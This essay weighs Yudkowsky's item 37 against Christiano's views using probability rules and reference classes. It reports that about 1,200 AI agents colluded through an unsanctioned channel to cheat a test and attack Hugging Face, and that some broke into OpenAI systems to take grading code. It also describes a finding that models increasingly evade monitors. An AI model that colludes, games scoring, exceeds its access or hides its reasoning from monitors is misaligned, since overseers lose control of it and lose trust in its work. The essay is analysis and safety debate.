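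METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 AI agents used an unsanctioned channel, though each was supposed to work in isolation. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it. According to METR's August report, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

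People noticed the failure but at first misunderstood why it happened. Willison wrote in July that the AI broke in to steal the answers, but METR later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026), a phrase that usually means an alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that could change what people believe or do. This one changed at least one mind. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding Yudkowsky's list intellectually convincing in 2022 but not doing much about it, because the danger didn't feel real until the break-in. In item 37 of that list, people also ignore the warning and learn from the failure, but this failure was survivable.

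Christiano's side can claim considerable support from this incident. Large numbers of agents cooperated against their developer's wishes, which was a serious and unfamiliar failure, and people discovered it while they could still investigate it and publish what they found. They learned, before any superintelligence existed, that isolated agents might find a way to communicate.

Yudkowsky's side can point to events before and after the attack. Weeks before it, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, five agents got into OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

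OpenAI responded to the break-in with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which sets out its findings and the steps it is taking on security, monitoring and alignment. Its leaders went further on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. So far this is only a proposal, and OpenAI has released stronger models since the break-in.

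Governments have been slower. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). In June, before the break-in, President Trump had called for a voluntary federal framework for early government access to top models. In early November his administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026), so outsiders can't easily tell whether the incident changed how the government tests models.

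The next warning may be harder to get. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

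This is uncomfortably like Viking 1, because developers could lose their means of finding mistakes. But researchers detected the problem using systems that people can still switch off, as Christiano said they could. That is reassuring only if they find another way to monitor models before they need it.

Some employees at AI companies have already become more pessimistic. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. Both companies have had trouble containing or controlling such models in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

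If Axios is right, the field has begun to produce pessimistic veterans before the first critical try, though item 37 suggests it might never do so. Yudkowsky could reply that their pessimism won't save anyone if companies keep training stronger models. Christiano, who said in 2022 that COVID had lowered his confidence in humanity's ability to rise to a challenge, might agree.

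## Does it follow that one should be pessimistic now?

Yudkowsky wants people to change their minds before they have even a small failure to learn from, such as seeing their own company's models resist containment. In *AGI Ruin* he tells them to "update now to the view you will predictably update to later," which he calls the Bayesian thing to do. The instruction is based on a real rule of probability, but he asks for more than the rule requires.

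### The rule and an example

Yudkowsky had explained the rule fifteen years earlier, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It concerns credences, the probabilities that a person gives to claims. Before you look at some evidence, your credence in a claim must equal the average of the credences you might hold afterwards, each weighted by how likely you think it is. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then

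P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

where P(H|E) means the probability of H if E is true. Anyone who expects, on average, to be less confident next year is already too confident.

Suppose a researcher expects to be 10% confident that alignment is easy if she runs into serious difficulties that nobody foresaw, and 90% confident if she doesn't. She thinks there is an 80% chance of such difficulties. Her confidence today should then be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%, which is 26%. If she accepted these figures and was still 70% confident that alignment is easy, she would be making the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

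The researcher can predict that she will probably end up at 10%, but she would be wrong to lower her estimate from 26% to 10% now, because she has a one-in-five chance of ending up at 90%. Carlsmith makes the same point in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, can be 99% sure of becoming more confident, but they can't raise their confidence in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

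Yudkowsky's wording is therefore imprecise. He seems to say that people should adopt the view they will most likely hold later, but under the rule they should adopt the average of the views they might hold later, weighted by probability. The researcher should be as pessimistic as the veteran only if she is certain to become a veteran.

Her answer also depends heavily on the 80%, which the rule doesn't supply:

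| Chance of serious unforeseen difficulty | Credence today that alignment is easy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 74% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 14% |

### When nobody is left to update

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related rule, the reflection principle, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases where this is bad advice. If you know a drug will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms, you shouldn't start believing today that you can fly. Briggs concludes that the principle applies fully only to people who are certain they will respond rationally to true evidence.

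Years of failure teach veterans where machines break, but can also leave them tired and bitter. A newcomer should therefore adopt a veteran's pessimism only to the extent that it comes from evidence.

Philosophers defend reflection by showing that someone who violates it can be led into a series of bets, some now and some later, that together lose money whatever happens. As Briggs notes, this works only if the person still has a credence when the later bets are offered, so it doesn't work if the person has died by then.

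Suppose the serious difficulties in the example would kill everyone. If the researcher averages only over the futures in which she survives, the only one left is the one where all goes well and she is 90% confident. She would then have to be 90% confident today, no matter how likely she thought the disaster was.

She can avoid this by imagining an observer who watches from a safe distance and survives whatever happens. The observer will end up at 10% or 90%, and the average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 26% again. Strictly, she doesn't need the observer or anyone else to hold a belief later, because every term in Yudkowsky's 2007 equation is a probability she holds today, including how likely alignment is to be easy if difficulties arise.

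Or she could ignore her future selves and ask how often people in her position turn out to be wrong. Briggs discusses a case from the philosopher Luc Bovens that closely resembles item 37. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. The Reflection principle seems to imply that she should lower her confidence now. The objection is that she only expects to get evidence against her hypothesis and doesn't have it yet.

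That is true, but the other scientists' record is evidence she already has. She should be less confident if she ignored it when she formed her opinion, but not if she had already allowed for it. Yudkowsky's argument is easier to defend as a claim about base rates, but it then needs a good set of past cases.

### Choosing the past cases

Statisticians call such a set a reference class. A useful class must be one somebody could have picked before knowing the results. Yudkowsky's newcomers don't qualify, because their problems are difficult by definition.

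First attempts at ambitious new technologies would qualify, and most of them probably ran into serious trouble. But Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) use similar examples to argue for optimism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They point out that cars, planes and electricity became much safer as engineers released new versions and fixed what went wrong. They say language models likewise became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and patching problems.

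Aviation supports both pessimism and optimism, because its pioneers met terrible difficulties they hadn't foreseen and their successors overcame most of them. The reference class suggests a high chance of serious difficulty, perhaps nearer 80% than 40%, and a high chance that people will eventually succeed if they can keep trying.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gives a reason to expect worse odds in alignment than in ordinary research. He observes that researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look solvable, or only just out of reach. People chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure it can be solved. A success rate taken from most other sciences would therefore be too high for alignment.

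### "Not easily" and "not at all"

A researcher who settles on a 26% chance that alignment is easy has concluded only that it is probably not easy. In his thirteenth disagreement, Christiano says that Yudkowsky often moves from pessimism about solving a problem easily to pessimism about solving it at all. He also accuses Yudkowsky of giving up on a line of research because one technique doesn't work immediately.

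Christiano's argument is partly logical. To show that a research program will fail, a critic has to rule out every version of it, including versions nobody has thought of yet, but Yudkowsky usually attacks a particular version. Christiano gives interpretability as an example. He agrees that the problem looks hard and that many people are unreasonably optimistic about it, but thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that it won't help. He complains that Yudkowsky makes more allowance for the unknown tricks a future AI might invent than for the unknown ideas of future researchers.

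If the first attempt has to work, even a moderately difficult problem is enough to kill you. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, and he put the steam engine near the easy end. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and inventors spent decades improving on it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered wagon. According to a popular story, it later ran into a wall because it lacked proper brakes, which no pump had ever needed. If a badly designed wagon would have killed everyone on Earth, an inventor in 1765 would have had to think of brakes, steering and everything else in advance, and would probably have missed something.

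This is a good reply if researchers get only one attempt of any kind. Christiano thinks they will get many useful attempts before the critical one, so he can still treat "not easily" and "not at all" as very different.

Two people could accept everything in item 37 and agree on the 26% credence that alignment is easy, but still disagree widely about humanity's chance of survival. Suppose that chance is 90% if alignment is easy, since companies might still be careless. If alignment isn't easy, survival depends on whether researchers solve it in time. Someone who gives them a 10% chance of doing so would put the overall chance of survival at about 31%, while someone who gives them a 70% chance would put it at about 75%.

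### Becoming a veteran without the failure

Becoming less confident also doesn't, by itself, improve a researcher's work. She could lower her estimate that her plan will succeed from 70% to 26% overnight and change nothing about the plan, while a colleague could stay at 60% and spend the next year trying to break his own. General pessimism lowers her confidence in every plan alike, so it doesn't help her choose between them the way a veteran engineer's knowledge of which parts are likely to fail would.

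Yudkowsky also wants people to look for flaws in their own plans. Item 43 of *AGI Ruin* describes a world in which key people take responsibility for this instead of leaving it to their critics. Item 39 connects the ability to notice lethal problems unprompted with "security mindset," the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. But Yudkowsky admits there that he doesn't understand this ability or know how to teach it. That makes the advice to "become that cynical old veteran right away" hard to follow, since people can imitate the veteran's cynicism much more easily than the skill.

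Christiano gives more practical advice to people who think the situation looks hopeless. He warns them not to assume some convenient fact that would make alignment easy, because they would probably guess the wrong one. He says they should try to improve the log odds of success, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this measure, going from 1% to 2% is about as large an improvement as going from 50% to 67%, so a pessimist who accepts it has plenty of reason to keep working.

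Yudkowsky himself is some evidence that people can learn without the disaster. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible and assumed it would figure out what was right on its own. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes realizing in late 2002 what his early plans would have led to. He saw that for six years he "hadn't been updating," and that he had to stop and admit he didn't know how to do this yet. He also saw that a person could do everything they were supposed to do and Nature would still be "allowed to kill you." He reached these conclusions by thinking about his own designs, without any machine having failed.

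The example is encouraging, but his change of view took six years. It also doesn't show that his new view was right, since nothing had tested that one either. One commenter asked how far such large past mistakes had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. The question is fair, because having been badly wrong in one direction is a reason to be less sure in general, as well as less hopeful.

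Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, also commented that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He expected the safety work to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a cautious group would be unlikely to finish first.

Another commenter brought up the early nuclear accidents. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, dropped a brick onto an assembly built around a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. His colleague Louis Slotin knew exactly what had happened. Nine months later Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died too. The laboratory then stopped people from doing such experiments by hand. If a friend's death didn't make Slotin careful enough, reading item 37 is unlikely to change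 many researchers. Rules that don't depend on anyone's attitude may do more good.

### Evidence for comfort and evidence for concern

Someone who has adopted the veteran's pessimism in advance still has to know when to give it up. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares have made this impossible, because the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that exist before superintelligence. When current systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained them to seem friendly, so their behavior reveals little about the systems' motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be hiding bad motives, but nobody believes the cookies are poisoned without specific evidence.

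The comparison with the coworker is weaker than it looks, because we have long experience of coworkers, almost none of whom have been poisoners, and no experience of superintelligence. A commenter on the essay objected more broadly that if an argument implies a danger will appear only in very capable systems, the fact that nobody has observed it yet doesn't refute the argument.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay limits what a pessimist can say here. It cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 about the trials of accused witches. A bad life was taken as proof of a woman's guilt, and so was a good one, since witches pretend to be virtuous. Yudkowsky points out that this violates probability theory, because if one result would raise your confidence in a claim, the opposite result must lower it.

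But the two changes needn't be the same size. Suppose you think an AI is as likely to be aligned as not. An aligned AI would pass a certain safety test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one would pass 90% of the time, because it would usually hide its goals. If the AI passes, your credence that it is aligned should rise from 50% to about 52%. If it fails, your credence should fall to about 9%. Passing a thousand similar tests might not raise it much further, because an AI that hides its goals in one may hide them in all of them.

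So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat friendly behavior as weak evidence and alarming behavior as strong evidence, but they can't dismiss friendly behavior entirely. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. He objects that this is "not how it works." The same objection applies to item 37. The absence of failures so far should make people a little more hopeful, even if Yudkowsky is right that most of them read too much into it.

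Events since November 2025 have been awkward for both sides. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, but the attack on Hugging Face eight months later looks like an extreme case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the more plausible future risks, but they hadn't suggested that it would look like this.

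The blogger Scott Alexander worries about the opposite mistake. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake about AI when they mock safety advocates for worrying about each new size of model.

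He gives a calculation using the war in Ukraine. One theory is that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of leading Russia to use a nuclear weapon, and the other is that the chance is zero. If you begin by thinking the two equally likely, then after three new weapons and no nuclear attack, the first theory should still have a probability of 48.5%. Three safe results are weak evidence against a theory that predicted only a small risk. If the first theory had put the chance at 90% each time, its probability would have fallen to about 0.1%.

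The same reasoning protects Yudkowsky, who expects the catastrophe only from AI stronger than today's.

Alexander limits his argument to dangers that become more likely until they are nearly certain, such as poisoning from a drug whose dose keeps rising. It doesn't work for someone who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy, because nothing guarantees that they ever will. He puts AI in the first group because he thinks it would be surprising if AI never became powerful enough to be dangerous. But an AI that is able to kill everyone might not try to. It is now hard to doubt that AI will become powerful enough, but Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether it will be misaligned. Alexander has shown that past false alarms are a bad reason to feel safe, though he hasn't shown that the next alarm will be real.

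Carlsmith suggests a check that applies to both optimists and pessimists. If your credences follow the rule, there should be at most a 50% chance that a given credence will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Someone who puts it at 99.99% should be at least 99% sure of never dropping to 99%.

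In 2023 he also listed some things that skeptics about AI risk might expect to see if they were right, such as slow, well-coordinated progress and no signs of deception or reward hacking. Researchers have since found plenty of deception and reward hacking, so skeptics who had counted on not seeing them should be more worried than they were. Pessimists could write a similar list of things they would not expect to see if alignment were as hard as they think, and item 37 would be easier to trust if it came with one.
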